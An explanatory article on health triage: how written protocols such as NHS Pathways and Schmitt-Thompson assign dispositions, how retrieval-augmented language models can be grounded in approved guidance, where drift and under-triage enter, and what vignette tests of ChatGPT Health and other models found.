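# Health triage advice from language models grounded in a fixed body of guidance

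## Triage, written guidance and why services rely on it

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and what kind of care they need. Much of it happens remotely, when someone with a symptom rings a helpline or opens a website to find out whether to call an ambulance, go to hospital, book an appointment or stay at home. The level of care that the service advises is called a disposition. NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, the instructions for the triage software behind England's NHS 111 helpline, defines a disposition more precisely as a skill set plus a time frame, so a GP within two hours and a GP within three days are different dispositions.

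For decades, nurses and call handlers have worked through written protocols to reach dispositions. Health services and companies now build applications in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes the person's account and recommends a disposition. Many first look up passages in an approved body of guidance. The aim is to base the advice on that guidance rather than on what the model learned in training. How much of the older system's safety carries over depends on what the protocols do.

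Dispositions can be wrong in two directions, and the harms are unequal. Under-triage means advising a less urgent disposition than the case needs, which can leave someone with a stroke or sepsis at home while the time for treatment runs out. Over-triage means advising a more urgent one. It seldom injures the caller, but it fills emergency departments and ties up ambulances that other people need. In September 2025 a man in the north of England with a serious bleed waited an hour and twenty minutes for an ambulance because demand was high, according to a June letter from NHS England (2026) to a coroner. NHS England did not attribute that demand to over-triage, but needless dispatches add to demand.

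Nurses' triage rules favor caution. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User’s Guide* (2026), the manual for a widely used North American set of protocols, treats moving a patient to a more urgent disposition as medically safe. It discourages moving a patient to a less urgent one and warns of legal consequences. If a nurse needs two protocols for one caller and their dispositions differ, the caller gets the more urgent one.

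### From the main complaint to a disposition

The Schmitt-Thompson set for office hours has 265 protocols for children and 268 for adults, most named after a symptom such as cough or vomiting. By the publisher's count, they cover over 98% of medical calls. The nurse tries to learn the caller's most serious symptom within the first minute, types in a search word and picks a protocol from the results. This choice matters a great deal because every later question comes from the chosen protocol. Many protocols prompt the nurse early on to switch if another fits better. For example, a nurse who has chosen the widespread rash protocol and suspects hives moves to the hives protocol. These prompts come after the questions that would send an ambulance, so switching protocols does not delay an ambulance.

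The questions are grouped by disposition, from most to least urgent. The nurse has to know the answer to every question in a group before moving to the next, but doesn't have to ask any that the caller has already answered. The first yes determines the disposition and ends the questioning. In the adult protocol for neurologic deficit, sudden numbness on one side of the body that is still present means calling 911 now, while one-sided weakness that came on over days or weeks means going to the doctor's office now. For abdominal pain in women, constant pain lasting more than two hours usually means going to an emergency department or urgent care centre, while mild cramps that have come and gone for over 48 hours mean an appointment today or tomorrow.

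A red flag is a symptom or fact that on its own calls for urgent care, and this ordering puts the red flags first. Home care, the lowest disposition, is recommended only when the answer to every question above it is no, so the recommendation is only as reliable as those answers. If a caller doesn't mention one-sided weakness, that doesn't count as a no, and the nurse has to find out whether they have it.

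NHS Pathways follows the same order with a different workforce. Most of the people who answer NHS 111 calls are health advisors, who have special training but are not clinicians, though they can reach a clinician at any hour. The questions are therefore about things that a frightened caller can see. The advisor asks whether there is or has been any bleeding, then whether it has been heavy in the last two hours, which may mean a mugful of blood for an adult and an egg cup for the youngest patients. An adult who has lost at least two mugfuls from a wound that is spraying or spurting blood gets a Category 2 ambulance, the second most urgent of five categories. If a dressing covers the wound, the advisor asks whether blood is soaking through. The advisor does not ask whether the bleeding is "controlled". The coroner in the case of the delayed ambulance complained about the lack of that question,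 although a different triage system had handled the call. NHS England defended the omission as deliberate, because the caller should not have to make a clinical judgement.

Even with set questions, much depends on the person reading them out. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported a coroner's finding that handlers could not depart from the prescribed wording, and that a caller who struggled with the medical terms gave inconsistent answers. In a March letter to another coroner, NHS England (2026) described a looser approach, in which almost every question comes with supporting information that advisors use to probe until the caller's reply fits one of the listed answers.

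No triage text can have a question for every situation. After a patient with a history of neurosurgery died in February 2025, a coroner raised concern that there was no dedicated route for such callers. NHS England (2026) replied in August that it could not add a question for every possible scenario. The assessment for vomiting does ask about any operation in the last seven days, but an earlier answer can end the triage before the advisor reaches that question. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau*, a coroner's report on preventing future deaths, describes another gap. NHS Pathways has no question about cyanosis, the bluish colour of skin short of oxygen, so that sign does not by itself trigger a Category 1 ambulance, the fastest response. Because such gaps are the same for every caller, correcting one in the text fixes it everywhere.

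### Owners, versions and audits

Each of the main bodies of guidance has an identifiable author who can correct it. Two doctors, Barton Schmitt for children and David Thompson for adults, write the protocols that carry their names. Panels of triage nurses, emergency physicians, primary care doctors and call-centre medical directors review the text, which changes every year, according to Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Why Schmitt-Thompson*. The company says in *Gold-Standard Nurse Telehealth Triage Guidelines* that it reaches 95% of medical call centres in North America.

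The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care owns NHS Pathways. NHS doctors, nurses and paramedics write it, and a National Clinical Assurance Group hosted by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges oversees the safety of its dispositions. A new version is released about every 12 weeks. All NHS 111 services and more than half of England's 999 emergency phone services rely on the system, and according to NHS England it is used for over 2.5 million triage assessments a month.

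The NHS website, which has around 650 million visits a year by NHS England's count, publishes condition pages for the public. Under the NHS's *Content policy*, one in-house clinician must approve all clinical information, two must approve anything new or heavily changed, and content must be reviewed at least every three years. The pages are meant to inform, and the NHS's *Terms and conditions* state that the site gives no medical advice on individual cases. A condition page does not lead the reader through ordered questions to a single disposition, so a system built on these pages has to do the triage itself.

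With a fixed text, callers who give the same answers should get the same advice whoever picks up the phone, and a tired nurse is less likely to leave out a question. The protocols also have to agree with one another. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as a reason not to customise them, since a local change to one can make it inconsistent with the others.

Services that use NHS Pathways have a set place to report problems. NHS England's *NHS Pathways Clinical Enquiries Management Process* describes a shared log where services record serious incidents, near misses and coroners' reports, and where they can search each other's entries. An entry gets top priority if NHS Pathways may be a root cause of actual or possible death or serious harm and a fix or workaround is needed within 24 hours. At least two doctors and two nurses or paramedics discuss each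 entry. If they agree on a change, the team checks it and runs test scenarios, and a few early-adopter services try it live before it goes to everyone.

Each change to NHS Pathways has a release number and a date. NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update* (2026) records that release 52.2.0, of 29 June 2026, added a question about whether a nail injury happened in the last 24 hours and updated the wording on adrenaline to reflect a new nasal spray. Some of the release's changes fit the advice to the services available. Dental dispositions now match new commissioning standards, and people who have had a painless skin lump for less than two weeks and have no fever get a less urgent primary care disposition, partly to ease demand on GPs. The skin lump change is a decision about how much over-triage to accept, which NHS England made openly, in advance and for every caller.

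A fixed text also gives investigators a standard for judging a call, so they don't have to rely only on their own opinion. In March 2025 a 999 caller reported a man who was blue, very cold and not breathing. The call began as Category 1 but dropped to Category 4 after further questions, and the ambulance service stood the ambulance down. According to NHS England, the service's later audit found that the handler had deviated from the process and should have probed more before the downgrade. The coroner concluded that the man had probably been dead for some time before the crew arrived.

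### Rule-based symptom checkers

Rule-based symptom checkers put this kind of guidance online without a language model. They ask the user fixed questions, and programmed rules turn the answers into a disposition. NHS 111 online runs on NHS Pathways. *Symptom Checkers and Nurse Telephone Triage*, from the software vendor ClearTriage, explains that Schmitt and Thompson wrote consumer versions of their protocols with simpler questions and slightly more cautious dispositions because no professional is doing the triage.

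The best-known test of such tools is *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2015). It tried 23 free checkers on 45 vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed correct level of care. Fifteen were emergencies such as pulmonary embolism, fifteen called for non-emergency care and fifteen for self-care. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, two physicians had rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements. The triage advice was right in 57% of 532 evaluations. It was right in 80% of evaluations for emergencies, 55% for non-emergency cases and 33% for self-care. Individual checkers' accuracy ranged from 33% to 78%.

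Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, broke those 2015 results down for the 11 checkers that could give all three kinds of advice:

| Advice from the checker | Emergency cases | Non-emergency cases | Self-care cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 79% | 32% | 18% |
| Non-emergency care | 17% | 58% | 36% |
| Self-care | 4% | 10% | 46% |

In the 2015 data, over-triage outnumbered under-triage by about 2.8 to 1. When Schmieding and colleagues tested 22 symptom checkers on the same vignettes in 2020, median accuracy was similar (55.8%, against 59.1% in 2015), but the ratio had fallen to 1.1 to 1 and the checkers missed over 40% of emergencies. The two samples only partly overlap, and five of the eight checkers in both had improved, so some of the change may come from which products were on the market. Accuracy alone would not have shown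 this change. One checker in the 2015 data, iTriage, recommended emergency care every time, which gives 33% accuracy and no under-triage on a set where a third of the cases are emergencies.

In both studies a researcher entered the cases, so neither tested whether a worried person would pick the right complaint from a menu and describe their own situation using the available answers. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found accuracies from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom checkers and from 47.3% to 62.4% for unaided laypeople.

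### Language models, parametric knowledge and retrieval

A language model, which is a program that continues text, can accept a person's description of their problem in their own words. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of writing. During this training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token more likely. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it.

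Parametric knowledge is what a model has learned from training. It is stored in the model's parameters, also called weights, and not in a document that someone could open. A model may have learned that sudden one-sided numbness suggests a stroke, but that knowledge has no owner or version number, and nobody can look up the sentence an answer was based on. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine*, add that training data stays fixed while medicine changes, that models produce statements with no factual basis, and that they have no access to a hospital's own guidelines.

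Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a response to those problems. A RAG system has a corpus, which here is the fixed, approved set of guidance documents it may draw on. Software searches the corpus for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. A model with weights $\theta$ ordinarily produces an answer $a$ to a question $q$ with probability $P_\theta(a \mid q)$. With retrieved passages $d$ in its input, that probability becomes $P_\theta(a \mid q, d)$. Updating the guidance means replacing a document instead of retraining a model, and the service can record which passages the model received and which version of each.

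The weights $\theta$ appear in both expressions, though. The model uses the weights that hold its parametric knowledge to interpret the passages, match them to the patient and word the advice. A RAG system can therefore still answer partly or wholly from that knowledge, and the reader may see no difference. Research has paid little attention to this. Of the 251 medical RAG studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 68 used clinical guidelines as a source and only 24 addressed safety.

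It is also unclear how far a passage's approval extends to an answer written from it. The NHS lets others reuse its website text and recommends that they refresh their copies every 24 hours. Under its terms, any rewording that changes the meaning or impact counts as an adaptation, as does any extract that loses context important to the meaning. Adapted text may lose its clinical approval and must not name the NHS as its source, and whoever uses it bears the risk. A service can stay within those terms by showing the retrieved passage unchanged, but may well breach them if a model paraphrases the passage to fit one person's symptoms.

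## How a system combines retrieval with reasoning over symptoms

Suppose someone types this into a triage service: "My left calf has been tight and swollen since yesterday. I had a knee operation two weeks ago. Is it just from resting so much?" The NHS web page *DVT (deep vein thrombosis)*, last reviewed on 30 April 2026, covers blood clots in a vein, usually in the leg. It lists swelling in one leg as a symptom and surgery as a risk factor. People who think they have DVT should ask for an urgent GP appointment or contact NHS 111. People with symptoms of DVT who also feel short of breath or have chest pain should call 999 or go to A&E (the hospital emergency department), because a clot can travel to the lungs and kill.

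Retrieval alone can't turn that page into advice for this patient. The page's urgent advice is for people who already suspect DVT, but this patient hasn't named the condition and suggests a harmless explanation for the swelling. The page also gives two dispositions, and the choice between them depends on breathlessness and chest pain, which nobody has mentioned.

A model that reasons without the retrieved page would probably link a swollen calf after surgery to a clot, since medical writing often does, but nothing ties its advice to this service's rules. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 731 pairs of cases for which the US and international editions of a clinical reference work give different guidance. Without the guidance, the models scored 11.1 percentage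 points higher on the US versions than on the international ones. On the international versions, some answers used local terms such as 999 but applied criteria more typical of the US. The cases concern clinicians' management plans, but a member of the public would be even less likely than a clinician to spot the mismatch.

### Finding the right page

Most retrieval work happens before any patient writes in. Software splits each document into chunks, usually of a few hundred words or less, and stores them in an index. If a split falls between the DVT page's urgent advice and its advice to call 999, a search may return the first without the second.

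*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems that differed only in how they split a reference text on nose surgery. Each system answered 30 questions about recovery, and two doctors judged the answers. Accuracy was 87% when the splits followed changes of topic and 50% when chunks had a roughly fixed length. The test was small and used an old model, but other work supports this result. In preliminary experiments for *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), fixed-length chunks of medical textbooks did about as well as no retrieval at all. *From PDF to Evidence* (2026) kept the tables, flowcharts and recommendations of 26 guidelines whole, and its search matched the recall of page-by-page retrieval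 with 3.8 times less text.

Each chunk also needs a label with its source, region and version. The previous NHS page on DVT, reviewed in March 2023, listed journeys of more than three hours as a risk, while the current page lists journeys of more than four. The review date doesn't change with every edit. The copy from May 2026 has the same review date as the copy from November, but the November copy lists more risk factors, including implanted medical devices. A service therefore has to record when it copied the text, or compare the text itself.

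An embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the model that writes the answer, then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a patient writes in, the same model turns the query into a vector $\mathbf{q}$, and the software compares it with each chunk's vector $\mathbf{d}$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

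$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With two numbers per vector instead of hundreds, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96.

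For the calf message, the search might produce the ranking below. The scores and both rankings are made up for illustration.

| Page | Similarity (illustrative) | Rank by similarity | Rank after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen ankles, feet and legs | 0.74 | 1 | 2 |
| Leg cramps | 0.71 | 2 | 5 |
| DVT | 0.69 | 3 | 1 |
| Knee replacement | 0.66 | 4 | 3 |
| Cellulitis (a skin infection) | 0.63 | 5 | 4 |

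A score of 0.69 measures how alike two texts are, not the probability of a clot. The patient's own theory about resting makes the query more similar to pages on harmless causes.

The designer must choose $k$, the number of results to pass to the model. With $k=2$, the model in this example would not receive the DVT page. Retrieval recall at $k$ is the share of questions for which the right document is among the $k$ retrieved. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alan Turing Institute prototype built on summaries of NHS condition pages. The prototype's recall was 51% at $k=1$, 76% at $k=5$ and 93% at $k=30$.

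Recall also depends heavily on the kind of question. When Bergamaschi and colleagues had a Gemini model pick up to five titles from a catalogue of 354, it included the right one in 97.3% of cases about treatment, where the condition is usually known or suspected. In cases where the symptoms could fit many conditions, recall fell to 56.1%. Most messages to a triage service are of this second kind, so tests with named conditions will overstate a triage system's recall.

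A larger $k$ raises recall, but it also gives the model more pages that don't apply. In the same experiments, the competing material largely offset the gains in recall beyond three titles, and condensed excerpts worked better than full documents for every model. An excerpt still has to contain everything the decision depends on, which for DVT means both the urgent advice and the 999 advice. One solution is to search small chunks but give the model the whole advice section containing the match.

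Many systems then rerank the results with a reranker, a model that reads the query together with each candidate. This takes longer than comparing stored vectors but can account for how the details combine. One swollen calf soon after an operation fits the DVT page much better than the page on cramps, so in the table DVT moves from third to first. Reranking can't recover a page that the first search missed, and Chan's team found no consistent improvement from it.

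### Writing the query from the whole conversation

When the service asks about breathlessness and chest pain, a patient's reply of "no, neither" is useless as a search query. A language model therefore writes a new query from the whole conversation, such as "swelling and tightness in one calf since yesterday, knee operation two weeks ago, no breathlessness or chest pain".

The rewritten query can also replace everyday words with the guidance's terms. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), rewriting improved the search results for 30 of 50 queries about COVID-19 research and worsened them for 16. A cautious design would search with both the patient's words and the rewritten query and merge the results. It would also keep the model's guess at the diagnosis out of the main query, because a search for "DVT" will find the DVT page whether or not the guess was right.

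When a system rewrites a query, losing a fact is worse than choosing a poor synonym. If the rewritten query leaves out the patient's operation, the remaining description fits a pulled muscle nearly as well as a clot. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), a study of how clinical language models lose accuracy when patients speak for themselves, includes a prompt for turning a patient's account into a standard case description. The prompt instructs the model to keep every number and every symptom, including symptoms the patient denies, and to add or infer nothing. Denials matter for triage because a patient who denies chest pain needs different next steps from one who doesn't mention it.

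### Follow-up questions and the disposition

Once the DVT page is in the model's input, the missing facts are easy to identify. Let $B$ stand for breathlessness and $C$ for chest pain, each recorded as yes, no or unknown. For someone whose symptoms fit DVT, the page's advice amounts to this rule:

$$\text{next step}=\begin{cases}\text{999 or emergency department} & \text{if } B \text{ or } C \text{ is yes}\\[2pt]\text{urgent GP appointment or NHS 111} & \text{if } B \text{ and } C \text{ are both no}\\[2pt]\text{ask} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

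The third line isn't on the page. It follows from the principle, which nurses already use, that a symptom the caller hasn't mentioned shouldn't be treated as absent. The system described in *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), however, works from a finished intake note and treats anything missing from it as absent. Applied to the calf message as it stands, that assumption would lead to the GP advice without anyone asking about breathing. The developers are working on a version that can record a finding as unknown and ask about it.

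Language models often skip asking about missing symptoms unless the system's design forces them to ask. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, gave 11 models patients' accounts at successive stages of disclosure, with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses kept to that step. The models had no guidance to work from, so a retrieved page that names the deciding symptoms might help. General ability doesn't seem to be enough. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) defines good triage as asking two or three targeted questions before making any recommendation. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard 36% of the time, despite scoring 94% for safety.

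Software can make the question compulsory. In *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), one component takes the next question from a flowchart, and another checks whether the patient has answered it. The system repeats the question if the reply is off-topic and tries to confirm the answer if the patient seems unsure. For the patient with calf symptoms, a service also needs a rule for when the patient doesn't answer. The safest rule is probably to give the 999 advice first, then the GP advice.

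A follow-up question is useful only if the reply can change the disposition. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models increasingly long portions of conversations between emergency department nurses and patients. Deleting the opening complaint changed how well the models rated urgency. Deleting parts of the later conversation made almost no difference, although the two models asked to list red flags from those later turns did find them. On 50 of the conversations, three clinicians' agreement with the reference rating was between 0.887 and 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best model's was 0.295. The models were not given a triage protocol and the conversations were simulated, so the gap could be smaller in a guided system. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's overall judgment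 of a conversation.

The alternative is to have the model fill in $B$ and $C$ and let ordinary code apply the rule again after each reply. The model still has to use judgement. If the patient writes "a bit puffed on the stairs, but I'm unfit", it has to decide whether that counts as being short of breath, and a wrong "no" leads to under-triage however reliable the code is. But this design records the judgement, so a clinician can check it.

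If the patient clearly answers no to both questions, the disposition is an urgent GP appointment or NHS 111. The reply should also tell the patient to call 999 for new breathlessness or chest pain.

### Citing and abstaining

Each retrieved passage has an identifier, and the model attaches one to each claim it makes. A citation is supported if the passage agrees with the claim, and faithful if the model also used the passage to produce the claim. If the model wrote the GP advice from parametric knowledge and then linked it to the DVT page, the citation would be supported but not faithful. The patient would see no difference this time, but if the NHS later changed its advice, the model might still give the old answer.

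When the corpus doesn't cover a case, the system also needs to be able to abstain, which means declining to advise and sending the person to a human or another service. Similarity search doesn't provide this ability, because it returns the $k$ nearest chunks however poorly they fit. Given a corpus about childhood illnesses, it would still return five results for the calf message. The model that reads the results must therefore be allowed to answer "none of these". The flowchart system can abstain by returning "no flowchart available", but that message isn't enough for a patient, who may take it as a reason to wait. The system should check for obvious red flags before abstaining, and then give the patient a way to reach a person.

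### What recall does to accuracy

A simple formula connects the two halves of the system. Let $R$ be retrieval recall at $k$, $a$ the accuracy when the right page is among those retrieved, and $b$ the accuracy when it is not. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = R\cdot a + (1-R)\cdot b$$

If the model must name the condition by choosing only among the retrieved pages, it can't answer correctly when the right page is missing, so $b=0$ and $A=R\cdot a$. Accuracy therefore can't exceed recall, however well the model reasons. At the Turing prototype's setting of $k=5$, accuracy could be at most 76%.

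Choosing a disposition is different because there are only a few options and many conditions share each one. If the search misses the DVT page but finds a page on skin infection that also advises an urgent GP appointment, the model can reach the right disposition from the wrong page. Even random guessing among three dispositions would be right a third of the time. The model may also recognise the danger from its training. So $b$ is above zero, and accuracy on dispositions can exceed recall.

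With the invented values $R=0.76$, $a=0.70$ and $b=0.45$, accuracy is $0.532+0.108=0.64$. Raising $k$ until $R=0.93$ would increase accuracy to about 0.68 if nothing else changed. But if the extra pages lowered $a$ to 0.66, accuracy would be only about 0.65, erasing nearly all the gain. In general, each additional point of recall raises accuracy by $a-b$ points, so better search helps most where having the right page makes a large difference.

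The formula doesn't distinguish under-triage from over-triage, and it counts an answer that is right by luck as a success. A patient who gets the right disposition from the skin infection page may never be asked about breathlessness. A service should therefore report $a$ and $b$ separately and count the under-triage in each.

### Where drift can enter

Drift is any departure from the guidance provided, whether the answer adds to it, changes it, omits part of it or relies on the model's memory instead. Drift can start at several points in the pipeline, and each point needs its own safeguard.

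| Where drift enters | How it could affect the calf advice | Design measure |
|---|---|---|
| A summary drops a red flag | A shortened DVT page loses the line on chest pain, or a summary of the chat loses the operation | Store advice sections word for word and check chat summaries against a list of recorded facts |
| The wrong page | The advice comes from the page on leg cramps | Filter by region and version, keep several candidates, and ask a question that separates them |
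| An altered threshold or urgency | "Urgent GP appointment" becomes "see your GP if it doesn't settle" | Fix the list of dispositions and copy numbers and time limits exactly |
| An added claim | The answer suggests massaging the calf, which the page doesn't mention | Remove any claim that no retrieved passage supports |
| An omission | The answer gives the GP advice without the 999 advice | Attach compulsory warnings to each disposition |
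| An answer from memory with a citation attached | The model answers from training and then links to the DVT page | Apply the page's rule in code and test the system with altered passages |
| A silent corpus | No page covers the symptom, but the model advises anyway | Permit "none of these" and hand over to a person |

Retrieving the wrong page is an error that is hard to catch because the answer can match its source perfectly. It would pass every citation check, and the patient would still get advice about cramps. An out-of-date page or one from another country causes the same problem. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave seven models a superseded edition of the guidance, all of them did worse than with no guidance. Some of the protection therefore has to come from the labels on the chunks, before the model writes anything.

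Altered details are probably the hardest errors for a reader to catch. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had a model answer questions about European heart guidelines from memory and then checked its claims against the text. Of 59 distinct errors that a doctor confirmed, 42% were wrong numbers, 24% changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10% were citations to a part of the guideline that didn't contain the claim. Retrieval should make such errors rarer, but a slight error about urgency in a triage answer would be just as hard to catch.

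*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) combines several of these defences in a system built for clinicians on a single source, the American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care. A model first routes the question to one section of the guideline. The software then collects that section's content in a fixed order, with formal recommendations first, then tables of diagnostic criteria, then explanatory text. Similarity to the question doesn't affect this order, so explanatory text that shares the user's words can't displace a recommendation.

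On the DVT page, the equivalent order would put the 999 and urgent advice at the top and the background below. That order suits choosing a disposition but suits search less well, because the page mentions surgery only in the background text, and the operation is one of the best clues that this is the right page.

Before ClinicBot shows an answer, a validation step applies three rules. Every claim must be supported by the retrieved evidence and cite a specific recommendation or table row. Any threshold must match the source character for character. If the section doesn't contain enough evidence, the system returns a refusal.

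In the ClinicBot paper's own worked example, a patient has a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. The retrieved recommendation defines prediabetes as 100 to 125 mg/dL, but ClinicBot's answer calls 130 prediabetes. Matching the text of a threshold doesn't check whether the patient's value meets it, so code should also make that comparison.

In a test on 30 questions, 19 of ClinicBot's answers were fully correct, 10 were correct but incomplete and one was wrong. The reported accuracy of 96% includes the incomplete answers. The paper describes the missing details as minor, but a third of the answers left something out, and none of the three rules checks for omissions. The test also didn't include a version without the ranking or the validation, so it can't show how much either contributed.

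Adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve the omission problem by itself. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Across eight designs, the checker scored a note with added or altered content below the intact version in 79% to 94% of pairs. When content had been removed, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. Listing the facts and checking each one against the note worked better, but the two methods that did this still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. Triage should be easier because clinicians can write the compulsory warnings for the DVT page once and software can check that every answer includes them, whereas Fox's team had to extract a new list of facts from every consultation.

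Checkers also raise false alarms. In the heart guideline study, only 284 of 606 flagged claims were real errors. The system rewrote every flagged claim, which fixed most of the real errors but also damaged some correct claims. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 errors known to be in the final answers. For triage, it seems safer to respond to a flag by showing the approved passage unchanged or passing the case to a person.

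None of these checks can show whether a citation is faithful, because they compare the finished answer with the source, and a model can produce a matching answer from memory. Testing faithfulness requires changing the passage, for instance by swapping the two dispositions on a test copy of the DVT page, and seeing whether the answer changes too.

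## Case-based tests of consumer health chatbots

Judging whether approved guidance makes a triage system safer requires knowing how well language models triage without it. Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, and the best-known vignette test examined ChatGPT Health, the part of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. ChatGPT Health had no fixed body of guidance. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes conversations "grounded" in the medical records and app data that a user connects, with search also available. Those records can show that a user has asthma but contain no rule for when an asthma attack needs an ambulance.

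### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the text included a remark from family or friends that played the symptoms down. They collected the 960 responses between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of ChatGPT Health's launch.

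Each prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had set the right answers from published guidelines, with close agreement (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They settled on one level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

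On the vignettes with a single correct triage level, ChatGPT Health chose that level in 35% of responses for home care, 93% for level B, 77% for level C and 48% for emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency responses (33 of 64), it under-triaged by choosing level C.

Those 64 responses cover only two illnesses, and so only four vignettes. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved an asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people short of insulin. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to those cases. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The same reviewer objected, in the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues, that most of the variations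 hardly changed the answers, so the 960 responses amount to fewer than 960 separate tests.

The asthma errors are still worrying. In the version with measurements, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Blood oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which can be an early sign that breathing is failing. ChatGPT Health repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences in its explanations. The researchers concluded that it recognises textbook emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness is progressing. The results fit that conclusion, but two illnesses are limited evidence for it.

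The remark from family or friends had a narrower effect than the headlines suggested. On vignettes with one right answer, it didn't significantly change the rate of under-triage (13.4% with the remark, 17.9% without). On vignettes with two acceptable levels, it raised the share of responses that differed from the chatbot's baseline answer from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of the 40 changed responses, with and without the remark, were less urgent than the baseline, and only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lowest level the physicians accepted. So the remark mostly moved advice between acceptable levels. This is still a concern for triage services, because borderline cases are common and relatives often make such remarks.

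OpenAI has since changed the product, launching a new version to US adults on 23 July 2026. The help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, still lists only the user's own records and health apps as data sources. On that page, OpenAI tells people with urgent symptoms to seek immediate professional help.

### The same cases in other formats

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse reported. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the prompt's format mattered. They gave the unvaried version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the companies' APIs instead of the consumer apps and supplying no corpus.

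The team presented the vignettes either in their original wording or rewritten in a patient's words with the same facts. A physician checked the rewrites and rejected eight, which the team replaced. For each wording, the models answered either with a letter or in free text. Two other language models then converted each free-text answer into a letter. The team instructed them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

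| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by a few points, but under-triage on the emergency vignettes tripled when free text in a patient's words replaced the original format. The judges scored every under-triage answer in that free-text condition as C, and these answers usually advised being seen the same day. For diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges scored "get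 seen today" as C. When the same message asked the models to choose a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

Part of the problem is that the scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. NHS Pathways could accommodate this advice, since one of its dispositions is to see a GP within two hours.

The format doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. On the asthma vignette with measurements, the six models chose D in all 12 runs of the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose C for the same prompt and for 13 of its 16 variants. Since the original prompt was identical, the difference must come from the product or its model. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a small model.

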